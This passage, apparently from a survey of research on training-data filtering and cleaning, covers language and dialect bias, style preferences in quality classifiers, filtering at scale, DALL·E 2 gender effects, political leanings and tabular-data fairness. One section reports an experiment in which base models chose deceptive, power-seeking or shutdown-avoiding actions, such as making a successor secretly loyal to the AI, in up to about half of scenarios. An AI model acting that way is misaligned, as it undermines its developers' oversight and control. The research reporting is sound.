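Pages from Asia tended to score low under several filters. The difference was small under the Gopher rules, which removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe, but CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Subject matter explains some of this, since 29% of Eastern Asian sites belonged to a group about industrial equipment that scored low everywhere. But when the team controlled for topic and length, Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent under all four language classifiers.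 Some of the pages contained paragraphs in a second language, and others were in English but full of product, personal and place names that the classifiers misidentified. A country's wealth was not significantly related to its scores.

These figures probably understate the effect of language identification, because Lucy and colleagues included only pages that fastText had already rated as more likely English than not. They also tested each filter alone, while developers usually apply several in a row. If three independent filters each removed 10% of most people's pages and 25% of one group's, 73% of most people's pages would remain but only 42% of that group's.

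### Dialect and identity

African American Language is a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. Its features include the habitual "be", as in "he be driving", which marks something a person does regularly. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic detector to search for African American Language in 12 training corpora. The detected share ranged from 0.007% of documents in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which applies little filtering. In FineWeb-Edu, which the team used as a baseline because of its strict filter, the share was 0.0009%, about a thirtieth of the share in FineWeb, the larger dataset it was filtered from.

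C4 allows a more direct test because it exists with and without its blocklist. According to counts from Deas and colleagues, the blocklist cut the dataset by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million, but it cut the documents that the detector classed as African American Language by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604. Some of that loss was intended, since the list removed many texts that annotators found offensive or stereotyped. But the blocklist also reduced the frequency of all 17 grammatical features that the team tracked, and it changed which of them were most common.

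The team also ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of texts that the detector had labelled as African American Language and as White Mainstream English, the variety common in news and on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the filters scored the African American Language texts lower on average. Wikipedia-based filters were among the exceptions, which is surprising because Wikipedia's style is formal.

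There are two reasons to be careful with the 13. The African American texts were about a third shorter on average, and both Lucy and Gururangan found that shorter texts score lower under most of the filters they studied, whatever the dialect. The detector is also unreliable. Its developers trained it on tweets. When three native speakers checked its results in C4, they confirmed African American features in only 45% of texts with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Deas and colleagues used only texts with a probability of at least 0.8 for the filter test, so a large part of their sample may have been text that a quality filter should reject.

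Counting documents also reveals little about who wrote them. The annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found African American features probably did not come from a native speaker. Some were advertisements by companies imitating the dialect. A filter that let more of this material through would raise the count without representing African Americans any better.

Filters differ in which other groups they affect most. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) examined web sentences that name people with a Wikidata entry. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. A quality filter based on Wikipedia removed more of the sentences naming men (15.1%, against 12.7% for women), and the gap was wider for a filter based on OpenWebText (44.6% against 33.1%). The paper's conclusion that filtering affects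 women most therefore holds for the word list but not for the quality filters, which removed far more text.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, collected 72,659 sentences that at least one of four word lists or toxicity filters had flagged. The C4 list had flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Because the sample contains only flagged sentences, these percentages don't measure how often filters remove sentences about transgender people overall. Two linguistics students who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the rate may differ for flagged text in general.

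### "Educational" text and Wikipedia's style

Filters like FineWeb-Edu's don't use an explicit reference corpus, but they may still reward a particular style. To test this, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and asked a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Then they scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

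All three classifiers scored the rewritten pages higher. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and from about 1.2 to 1.6 with each of Nvidia's. At the cutoff of 3, about 6% of pages failed FineWeb-Edu's filter before rewriting but passed afterward (the paper's abstract gives about 7%). For Nvidia's classifiers, the figures were 5% and just over 7%. In a further test on 26 subject areas, FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored rewritten pages higher in every area, though science pages scored much higher than most others with or without rewriting.

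Presentation affects the score, but it did not change the filter's decision for the great majority of pages. It is also hard to say how much of the effect is a mistake, because a rewritten page may be better organised and free of menus and advertisements, which arguably makes it more educational. The experiment used only one target style, so it can't separate a preference for Wikipedia's conventions from a preference for tidy prose in general. The language model that rewrote the pages may also have changed their content, even though it was asked to change only the style.

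Part of the problem seems to come from Llama 3.1 70B, the large model that supplied the original ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to rate 100 documents by the same written criteria, with three students rating each document. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for typical pages.

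Developers now adapt such filters to other languages, which could spread any preferences in the originals. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) concludes that the adaptation doesn't inherently add regional or cultural bias, provided that the English classifier and the model that converts text into numbers have none. The results on topic and occupation give reason to doubt that English quality classifiers meet this condition.

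### Language ideology

In sociolinguistics, a language ideology is a common, often unspoken belief about language that justifies its social use and structure, such as the belief that standard English is inherently clearer or more correct than other varieties. Gururangan and colleagues argue that treating any corpus as high quality commits a developer to such an ideology. OpenAI chose Wikipedia, books and popular links as examples of good text, and so adopted a standard that favours the kinds of people who write such text, whether or not anyone there thought that rural students write badly. Wikipedia's editors, for instance, are mostly men and seldom come from rural areas.

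Every corpus has to adopt some standard for choosing texts. Nobody can collect a random sample of everything people have written, and an unfiltered web crawl would still favour those who publish the most online. Other measures of quality also favour some writers over others. Gururangan and colleagues accept this, including for the standards they used for comparison. For example, they cite a 2016 count in which 84% of Pulitzer Prizes since 1918 had gone to white authors and 84% to men. They conclude that no corpus is truly general-purpose, and ask developers to choose texts for a stated purpose and explain the choice.

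The reply is right, but it weakens only part of the criticism. If every corpus reflects a language ideology, reflecting one can't be a fault in itself. A developer can still be at fault for choosing a standard that doesn't suit the purpose, or for giving no reason for the choice. Wikipedia is a sensible standard for a system that answers factual questions in formal English, but it is harder to defend for a chatbot that has to understand people who don't write like an encyclopaedia.

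Most developers would probably defend their filters by citing benchmark scores. Deas and colleagues note that the benchmarks draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions, which are unlikely to contain African American Language. If so, a filter could remove nearly all African American Language from the training data without lowering those scores.

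## Does the choice of filter show up in scores, in behaviour, or in both?

Developers usually filter training text to improve scores, so they often compare the scores of models trained on differently filtered text. Far fewer experiments seem to also check whether a filter changed whom the model portrays or which actions it prefers.

### Two filters with the same average

Hugging Face could choose between two large filtered datasets of English web text to train SmolLM2, a model of 1.7 billion parameters. FineWeb-Edu contains pages selected for educational value, while DCLM, from the DataComp-LM project, contains pages selected because they resemble instructions and Reddit explanations. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) trained one model on 350 billion tokens of each dataset, with every other setting the same, and two more models on blends of both.

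| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad exam) | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| ARC (school science) | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 |
| Average | 51.6 | 51.5 | 52.0 |

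FineWeb-Edu produced higher scores on all three academic benchmarks, and DCLM did so on all three tests of everyday reasoning. The largest gaps, on ARC and CommonsenseQA, are about four points each and run in opposite directions, but the two models' averages across all six benchmarks differ by only 0.05 points. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the choice of filter makes almost no difference to performance, and would not see that choosing between the separate scores means deciding how much school science matters relative to common sense.

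Ben Allal and colleagues chose the 60/40 blend, which scored close to the better dataset on most benchmarks. A 40/60 blend did worse than either dataset alone on ARC, OpenBookQA and PIQA. There is no obvious reason why mixing would cause this, so gaps of a point or two in this comparison may be noise.

### Filtering and computing power

A filter that raises scores for one developer can lower them for another who has more computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. A repetition filter and a filter based on common English words each left roughly half of the text. An English-language filter left 28.2%. The combined rules behind RefinedWeb, another web dataset, left 13%. DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier to those rules, left 2.1%, or about 14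 million tokens.

They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on the whole sample and on each filtered version. The models could go through the same data many times, because the aim was to find the best result each dataset could produce, however much training it took. The main measure was loss, the average of −log p over the tokens in a test set, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss is better. Guessing evenly among all possible tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, while a loss of 3.37 corresponds to a typical probability of about 3.4% for the right token.

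Filtering was clearly better for the smallest model. Even after 100 billion tokens of training, the unfiltered sample showed no sign of overtaking four of the five filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five, and larger models reached that point with less training. The billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered sample had the lowest loss in the comparison, 3.37.

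Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can handle bad text with parameters that don't interfere with the ones it uses for good text. To test the limits of this, they added junk to the training data, including extra web pages whose words they had shuffled. At 330 million parameters, all but one of the models trained with shuffled pages eventually had a lower loss than the model trained without them. The exception had eight times as much shuffled text as real text, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. A shuffled page about France still contains "France" and "Paris", so a model can learn something from it.

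The models trained on DCLM-Baseline might have done worse only because 14 million tokens is so little text that they had learned all they could from it. The team therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline. Models trained on the unfiltered sample still did better when they were large enough and trained for long enough.

Commercial developers filter pools far larger than 670 million tokens. To predict what would happen at that scale, the team increased the sample in steps to 10 billion tokens and compared unfiltered text with text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules alone. The amount of training needed before unfiltered text gave better results grew faster than the sample. A billion-parameter model needed roughly one pass through the smallest sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens and ten through 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model did better with unfiltered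 text on the smallest sample, but on the largest its results with unfiltered text never caught up with those from filtered text.

Mohri and colleagues extend these trends to a pool of 240 trillion tokens and estimate that unfiltered text would start to outperform filtered text at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. This is 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they cite for the largest training runs so far. The fitted lines match the measured points closely (R² above 0.99), but the full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample measured. A full crawl also contains more duplicate pages than a small sample, and newer crawls contain more machine-written text. The researchers expect filtering to stay important wherever computing power is limited, which they estimate is true of every developer today.

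Mohri and colleagues measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia. The first two are themselves filtered, and a language model wrote the third. The model trained on the unfiltered sample therefore did better on the kind of text that filters favour, even though the test sets are in English and more than 70% of the sample had failed the English filter. This strengthens the case against filtering, but these test sets don't measure how well the models predict dialect, forum chat or the small-business pages that quality filters tend to discard. A model trained on unfiltered text would presumably do better on those, but that is a guess.

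### When loss and benchmark scores disagree

Nait Saada and colleagues found that a filter can improve a model's benchmark scores while worsening its loss. They trained models of 350 million parameters on web text filtered with increasing strictness, using quality classifiers built from several reference corpora. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of easy school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. Loss on the reference corpus itself usually fell at first and then rose again. For two of the reference corpora, strict filtering made models predict the reference texts worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

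To find out why, the team sorted one of these corpora, KnowledgePile, into ten equal groups by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring group and sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring one. The lowest-scoring texts look most like the ordinary web, so a strict filter discards the web pages that would have helped a model learn them. The model therefore gets worse at predicting part of the corpus that was supposed to define good writing. ARC-Easy scores don't fall, because the highest-scoring texts are also the most similar to ARC-Easy.

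Using ARC-Easy itself as the reference corpus gave the best ARC-Easy scores, and with that reference, stricter filtering improved both accuracy and loss. A developer can therefore raise a test score by choosing reference texts that resemble the test, whether or not the model gets better at anything else it is meant to do.

Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a more demanding definition of quality. A model trained on the cleaner of two collections should do better than one trained on the dirtier, even when both are tested on the dirtier text, because clean examples are easier to learn from. They observed this with mixtures of clean and dirty documents, but not with text selected by quality classifiers. They conclude that the classifiers measure something closer to style or subject.

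These findings also complicate the case against filtering. Mohri and colleagues relied mainly on loss because it usually tracks benchmark performance. Their benchmark results followed roughly the same trends as loss but were much noisier. If a strict filter can raise the loss and still improve a benchmark score, the amount of computing power at which unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text may differ between that benchmark and loss.

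### Men and women in DALL·E 2

In one experiment with images, a filter changed how a model portrayed people. In 2022, OpenAI described how it had prepared the training data for DALL·E 2, a system that generates images from written descriptions. It wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content from hundreds of millions of captioned internet images so that the model wouldn't learn to produce such images.

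The company wrote a definition of each category, gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples and trained classifiers on them. It then improved the classifiers in rounds, with human labellers checking images that the current classifier had flagged, to reduce false alarms, and images similar to ones it had missed. The company set the threshold to catch as many bad images as possible, even if that meant losing many good ones, because it reasoned that a model can learn new things later but it is hard to make a model forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't violate the company's content policy.

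To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. The filtered model generally produced less explicit content, as intended, but it also produced fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, while the filtered model generated men almost exclusively.

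The company suggested two causes. Pictures of women in the dataset may be sexualised more often than pictures of men, in which case even a perfectly accurate filter would remove more of them. The classifiers may also have been biased. To measure the effect on the data, the company counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

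If "man" and "woman" had been equally common before filtering, the share of "woman" would have fallen from 50% to 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.94), or 47.8%. A shift of about two points hardly seems enough to explain why the images of executives went from mostly male to almost all male. The losses may have been concentrated in certain kinds of picture, or training may have amplified a small imbalance. OpenAI didn't report how many images it generated for this prompt, so chance may also have contributed.

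The company corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. It gave the example of a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two cats remain for every dog, and counting each dog twice restores the balance.

Real datasets have no ready list of affected categories, so the company trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal samples of both. The weight of an image x is

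w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x).

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Because the samples are equal in size, this ratio shows how common such images are in the unfiltered data relative to the filtered data. In the example with pets, dogs fell from 1/2 of the data to 1/3, which gives them a weight of 1.5. Cats rose from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives them a weight of 0.75, so each dog again counts twice as much as each cat.

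This classifier has the same basic design as a quality classifier, but the company used it to undo a filter. It kept the classifier simple because the aim was to detect broad categories of image that the filters had made rarer, and a more powerful one might have learned the filters' exact rule instead.

With the new weights, "woman" was 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data and "man" was 1% more frequent. (OpenAI's post gives the two words in the opposite order here, but the old values beside them make clear which is which.) When OpenAI trained the filtered model further with these weights, its output came much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had revealed the problem.

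This is causal evidence that the filter changed the model, because the two versions of GLIDE differed only in their data and correcting the data largely reversed the effect. It is less clear whether performance stayed the same, because the company didn't report an overall quality comparison for these two models. It did report one for a different change to the data, the removal of near-duplicate images, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset. Human evaluators slightly preferred the model trained on the remaining images, but the company didn't report whether removing duplicates had also changed the balance between men and women.

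Reweighting makes the remaining pictures of women count for more, but it can't restore the variety lost when the filters removed others. It also uses the unfiltered dataset as the standard, and a model trained on that dataset already generated more male executives than female ones. The company's stated aim was only to keep the filters from adding to the model's bias.

### Text about AI systems

Some researchers suspect that the news, research and fiction about AI in a language model's training data influence how the model acts when someone addresses it as an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove text about AI, along with text that mentions other intelligent nonhuman characters in a negative way. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the documents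 in the main training phase and 7.9% in a shorter later phase. The team replaced them with repeats of other documents to keep the amount of training the same.

Two other models learned from the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set of documents, AI systems facing high-stakes decisions behave well, and in the other they behave badly.

The team then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The team calls an action misaligned if it involves behaviour such as deception, seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, wrote some of the scenarios from articles and the rest from textbooks. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article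 scenarios, but not those in the textbook scenarios.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 and 18 points when they removed text about AI, and by 36 and 34 points when they added documents about well-behaved AI. Doing both gave results comparable to adding the documents alone, so filtering contributed little once the documents were included.

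The experiment supports the conclusion that the data had a causal effect, but the size of that effect is somewhat uncertain. The team had the resources for only one training run per condition, and its error margins cover only the wording and order of the questions, not the random seed. Each question had two options, so a model that guessed would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, and the unfiltered model's 45% may reflect guessing more than any tendency to misbehave. The blocklist flags almost a tenth of all documents, including much more than stories about dangerous machines, so it is unclear which part of the removed text made the difference.

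Filtering hardly changed performance. After further training to turn the models into assistants, the average score across seven benchmarks was 49% for the unfiltered model and 48% for the filtered one. The largest drop was five points on CUTE, a test of how well a model handles the characters in a word, and no other score fell by more than two points. A developer who tolerates a two-point drop in the average would count this filter as performance-neutral, even though it changes what the model tends to choose. Adding the documents about well-behaved AI throughout training lowered the average slightly more, to 45%.

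However, the scores and the preferences were measured at different stages, and the rates in the table are for base models, before assistant training. That training reduced the differences between models but didn't remove them. With a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action in 34% of the article scenarios, against 9% for the model that had learned from good examples. The model that had learned from bad examples had done worse than the unfiltered one before this training, but now did better. A filter's effect on a base model may therefore not carry over to the finished assistant, and could even reverse.

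### Political content

Several studies have found that language models tend to lean left on political questions. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for the same tendency in the models' training data. They sampled documents from six datasets behind the Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia models, and used two other language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

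Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was 1.7 to 2.6 in the four pretraining datasets, and 4.5 and 6.3 in two datasets for the later training of Olmo 3. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents took either side. The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets also showed an imbalance toward the left.

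The team then compared the data and the models on eight policy areas, such as migration, social welfare and environmental protection. A dataset's stance on a policy was

(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. To measure a model's stance, the team had it respond to 239 statements from European voting guides. It collected 2,160 answers per statement, using different wordings and instructions, to see how consistently the model agreed or disagreed. Across seven pairs of a model and its training data, the average correlation between the two stances was 0.88. The lowest, for Pythia, was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

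Ceron and colleagues state that this evidence is correlational, and there is good reason for the warning. Each correlation rests on only eight policy areas, and the pretraining datasets closely resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a model correlates at 0.88 with its own data, it must correlate at 0.71 or more with any dataset that correlates at 0.96 with that data. The high correlations therefore don't establish that a model's opinions came from its own training data in particular. They could also come from something common to English web text, or to the way language models answer questionnaires.

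All six datasets leaned in the same direction on every policy area, even though their developers had filtered them in different ways, but the strength of the stance varied. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which the team considers the least curated, differed significantly from the Olmo 3 pretraining datasets on foreign policy and economic policy. The team concludes that filtering mostly preserves a dataset's political direction while changing its strength on some issues. That is plausible, but the datasets also draw on different sources, so the filters may not be responsible for the differences. A causal test would apply two filters to the same text, train a model on each result and give both models the questionnaire.

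### Removing one kind of knowledge

Sometimes a developer filters data to change the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to publish models that know little about biological weapons but are otherwise normal. Anyone who downloads a model can modify it, and a few hundred steps of extra training usually undo safeguards that developers add at the end of training. The team hoped a model that had never learned the material would be harder to corrupt.

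The team compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on biology with possible military uses. The stronger filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The weaker filter used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the final phase and removed only about half of them. The team trained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on each filtered version of the text and one on the unfiltered text.

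The team measured the dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test about related but less harmful facts. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave 46% accuracy, so the team discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version that never shows the model the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. But the models could still use the information when the prompt contained it, so filtering offers little protection if the model can search the web.

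O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline on unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU without its biology topics. A large change in the target with no measurable change elsewhere is close to what a developer wants from a filter. The team suspects the filter worked because precise scientific facts appear in only a small share of documents. They contrast such knowledge with what they call propensities, such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests, which don't depend on particular facts. In earlier studies by other teams, removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

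The experiment on text about AI supports only part of this distinction, because removing text did change a propensity, though adding text changed it more. The two experiments are easy to compare because Tice and colleagues started from the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained. ("Unfiltered" refers only to the topics under study, since the training text had already passed DCLM's quality filter.) Both teams removed about a tenth of the documents or slightly less, and average scores on general benchmarks barely changed. A developer who saw only those scores couldn't tell that one filter had removed knowledge of dangerous biology and the other had changed how the model responds to moral choices.

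The same benchmarks could also miss side effects that neither team was looking for. In the final phase of training, the classifier would have kept almost half of the documents that the stronger biology filter removed, so that filter discarded a lot of harmless science. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model's behaviour in unpredictable ways that standard benchmarks don't cover.

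## How does preparing a table of data change who is treated fairly?

Banks, hospitals and courts keep many of their records about people in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each fact. These tables have gaps, typing errors and categories with few members, and most training software can't use them until someone has cleaned them. Each cleaning step may take only a line of code, and developers who compare several methods usually keep the one that gives the highest accuracy.

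### Missing entries

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers, 800 of them citizens and 200 migrants. Migrants more often lack the papers to prove their income, so 40% of them have no income recorded, compared with 10% of citizens. The bank can drop the incomplete rows or fill each blank with the average of the recorded incomes, $37,900.

| | Citizens | Migrants |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 800 | 200 |
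| Income missing | 80 | 80 |
| True average income | $40,000 | $25,000 |
| Rows left after dropping | 720 | 120 |
| Average income after filling | $39,800 | $30,100 |

Dropping rows cuts the migrants' share of the data from 20% to 14%, so the model has less data about them to learn from. Filling in the missing incomes keeps all 200 migrants, but it gives 80 of them an income $12,900 above their group's average. This doesn't necessarily help migrants, because one who earns $20,000 looks richer than he is, while one who earns $60,000 looks poorer. The model then learns a weaker link between migrants' income and repayment than exists.

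Let p be the share of a group's entries that are missing, m the group's average, v its variance (a measure of spread) and c the value used to fill the gaps. If the gaps are random within the group, the average squared error across the whole group is

p × [v + (m − c)²].

*Fairness without Imputation* (2021) identifies three differences between groups that can make it unfair to fill in missing values with the average: the share of values missing, the group average and the variance. These match the three parts of this formula.

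Filling each gap with the average of the person's own group, an obvious remedy where the law allows it, can make errors more unequal than using the overall average. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022) shows that this happens under many patterns of missing data. For instance, if only well-paid migrants can document their income, their average documented income could be higher than the overall average, and so even further from the missing incomes.

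Most people drop rows with missing values. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, cite a 2012 review by Eekhout and colleagues in which 81% of studies did so, and note that many statistical packages do it by default. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) found that most software libraries for fairness research also drop these rows. Dropping rows is therefore often a conventional choice.

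### Outliers and scaling

An outlier is a value far from the rest. It may be a typing error or a correct value for an unusual person, and a rule based only on the numbers can't distinguish the two. Suppose 900 full-time employees work 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42 hours a week, in equal numbers, and 100 part-timers work 15. One common rule flags values more than three standard deviations from the average. Another flags values that fall outside the middle half of the data by more than 1.5 times the range of that half.

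| Rule | Hours accepted | Part-timers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard deviations | 14.6 to 60.4 | 0 of 100 |
| Middle half of the data | 33.5 to 45.5 | 100 of 100 |

If most part-timers are women, deleting the rows flagged by the second rule removes mostly women from the data. Keeping those rows but replacing the flagged values with the average records every part-timer as working 37.5 hours.

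Cleaning data by hand introduces its own distortions. *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* (2026) reports that several cognitive biases systematically influence how people clean data, whatever their seniority or role, and warns that the resulting decisions can remove valid but atypical records.

Scaling puts columns on a common scale, typically by dividing each by its standard deviation. It matters most for methods that compare people by distance, such as nearest neighbours, which predicts that a new applicant will behave like the most similar people on record. For example, an applicant might be 30 and earn $30,000, in a table where the standard deviations are 15 years for age and $10,000 for income.

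| | Age | Income | Distance, unscaled | Distance, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower P | 31 | $34,000 | 4,000 | 0.4 |
| Borrower Q | 60 | $31,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 |

Without scaling, a difference of one dollar counts as much as a difference of one year, so the applicant's nearest neighbour is the 60-year-old. Scaling makes the 31-year-old the nearest neighbour instead, which changes the prediction if one of the two repaid and the other defaulted. *FairPrep* (2019), a framework for testing methods that aim to make models fairer, includes scaling among the steps to vary. The larger experiments below did not compare ways of scaling, so the usual effect of scaling on fairness remains unclear.

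### Merging and leaving out small groups

Developers often combine categories with few members into one called "other". The next table counts creditworthy applicants whom a model wrongly rejects.

| Group | Applicants | Wrongly rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 850 | 170 | 20% |
| Group C | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Group D | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| C and D merged | 150 | 30 | 20% |

The model rejects members of Group D at twice the majority's rate, but a fairness check on the merged table finds no gap. Leaving C and D out of the table would also hide this disparity. If the model uses the category as an input, merging also prevents it from learning anything specific about either group.

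Merging small groups can be reasonable because error rates measured on only a few people are imprecise. If a model misjudges 40% of a group with only 20 members in the test set, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way, and a developer might well hesitate to report that figure.

### Automated cleaning in 26,400 models

In *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024) trained and tested 26,400 models to find out how often data preparation changes the resulting model. They used five datasets with between 1,000 and 378,817 records each: two on income from US censuses, two on credit and one on heart disease. They compared men with women, white people with others, and older people with younger people.

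For each combination of dataset, cleaning method and type of model, they split the data at random 20 times and trained five models per split. They compared the 100 scores with those of models trained on uncleaned data, using a significance test corrected for the number of comparisons.

The study tested three kinds of cleaning. It replaced missing values with an average, the most common value or a marker meaning "missing". It replaced outliers with a typical value, but did not test removing the people who had them. For suspected labelling errors, such as a good borrower recorded as a bad one, software flipped the label. Most models can't learn from blanks, so the "uncleaned" version of a table with missing values left out the incomplete training rows. The first comparison is therefore between filling in missing values and dropping the rows that contain them.

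The team measured fairness by equal opportunity, which compares the share of deserving people the model approves in each group, and by predictive parity, which compares the share of approved people who were deserving. The table counts how often cleaning widened or narrowed the gap between groups, including only comparisons in which accuracy did not change significantly.

| Cleaning step | Measure | Comparisons | Gap widened | No clear change | Gap narrowed |
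|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling missing values | Equal opportunity | 47 | 17 | 28 | 2 |
| Filling missing values | Predictive parity | 47 | 2 | 37 | 8 |
| Replacing outliers | Equal opportunity | 57 | 11 | 46 | 0 |
| Replacing outliers | Predictive parity | 57 | 2 | 49 | 6 |
| Flipping labels | Equal opportunity | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Flipping labels | Predictive parity | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the 214 comparisons where accuracy did not change, cleaning made models less fair in 36 (17%), fairer in 18 (8%), and neither in the remaining 75%. Fairness changed far more often in the other 422 comparisons, where accuracy did change, getting worse in 42% and better in 21%. So cleaning can change fairness without changing accuracy, but in this study the two usually changed together, and a developer who watched accuracy would have had some warning that the model had changed.

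The lack of a significant change doesn't prove that accuracy stayed the same. Many of the comparisons also share a dataset, so 17 results out of 47 are much less than 17 independent pieces of evidence.

Filling in missing values mostly worsened one measure of fairness, equal opportunity, and mostly improved another, predictive parity. Guha and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model approves similar proportions of both groups but overlooks more of the deserving people in one. The figures fit the claim about overlooked people, but they don't establish that the model approves similar proportions. Predictive parity measures what share of the approved people deserved approval, and a model can satisfy it while approving very different proportions of each group.

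Whether cleaning helped or harmed fairness also depended on how the team defined the groups. When they compared people privileged on two counts with people disadvantaged on both, such as white men with black women, cleaning helped more often than it harmed. With accuracy unchanged, it narrowed the gap in 19 of 110 comparisons and widened it in 9. These comparisons leave out people privileged on only one count, such as white women and black men.

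Replacing outliers lowered accuracy in 48% of configurations, although the paper's abstract describes cleaning as unlikely to worsen accuracy. That description does fit the handling of missing values, which lowered accuracy in 13%. The outlier rule based on the middle half of the data worsened fairness most often, in half of all cases, compared with a quarter for the rule of three standard deviations. The team suspects that the middle-half rule wrongly flags too many records, as it does with the part-timers above.

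No cleaning method was best in every case. In 37 of 40 combinations of dataset, group, error type and fairness measure, at least one method did not reduce fairness, but in only 17 did a method improve both fairness and accuracy. For missing categorical values, inserting a marker that means "missing" improved fairness more often than other methods did (27 cases against 22), perhaps because it preserves the information that a value was absent.

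The team had no error-free version of any dataset, so they couldn't check whether the cleaning had made the records more correct. They repeated the whole study on a second, identical machine and got the same results. While preparing the study, they also found that a bug in the existing benchmark software they built on sometimes attached results to the wrong cleaning method.

### Dropping against filling

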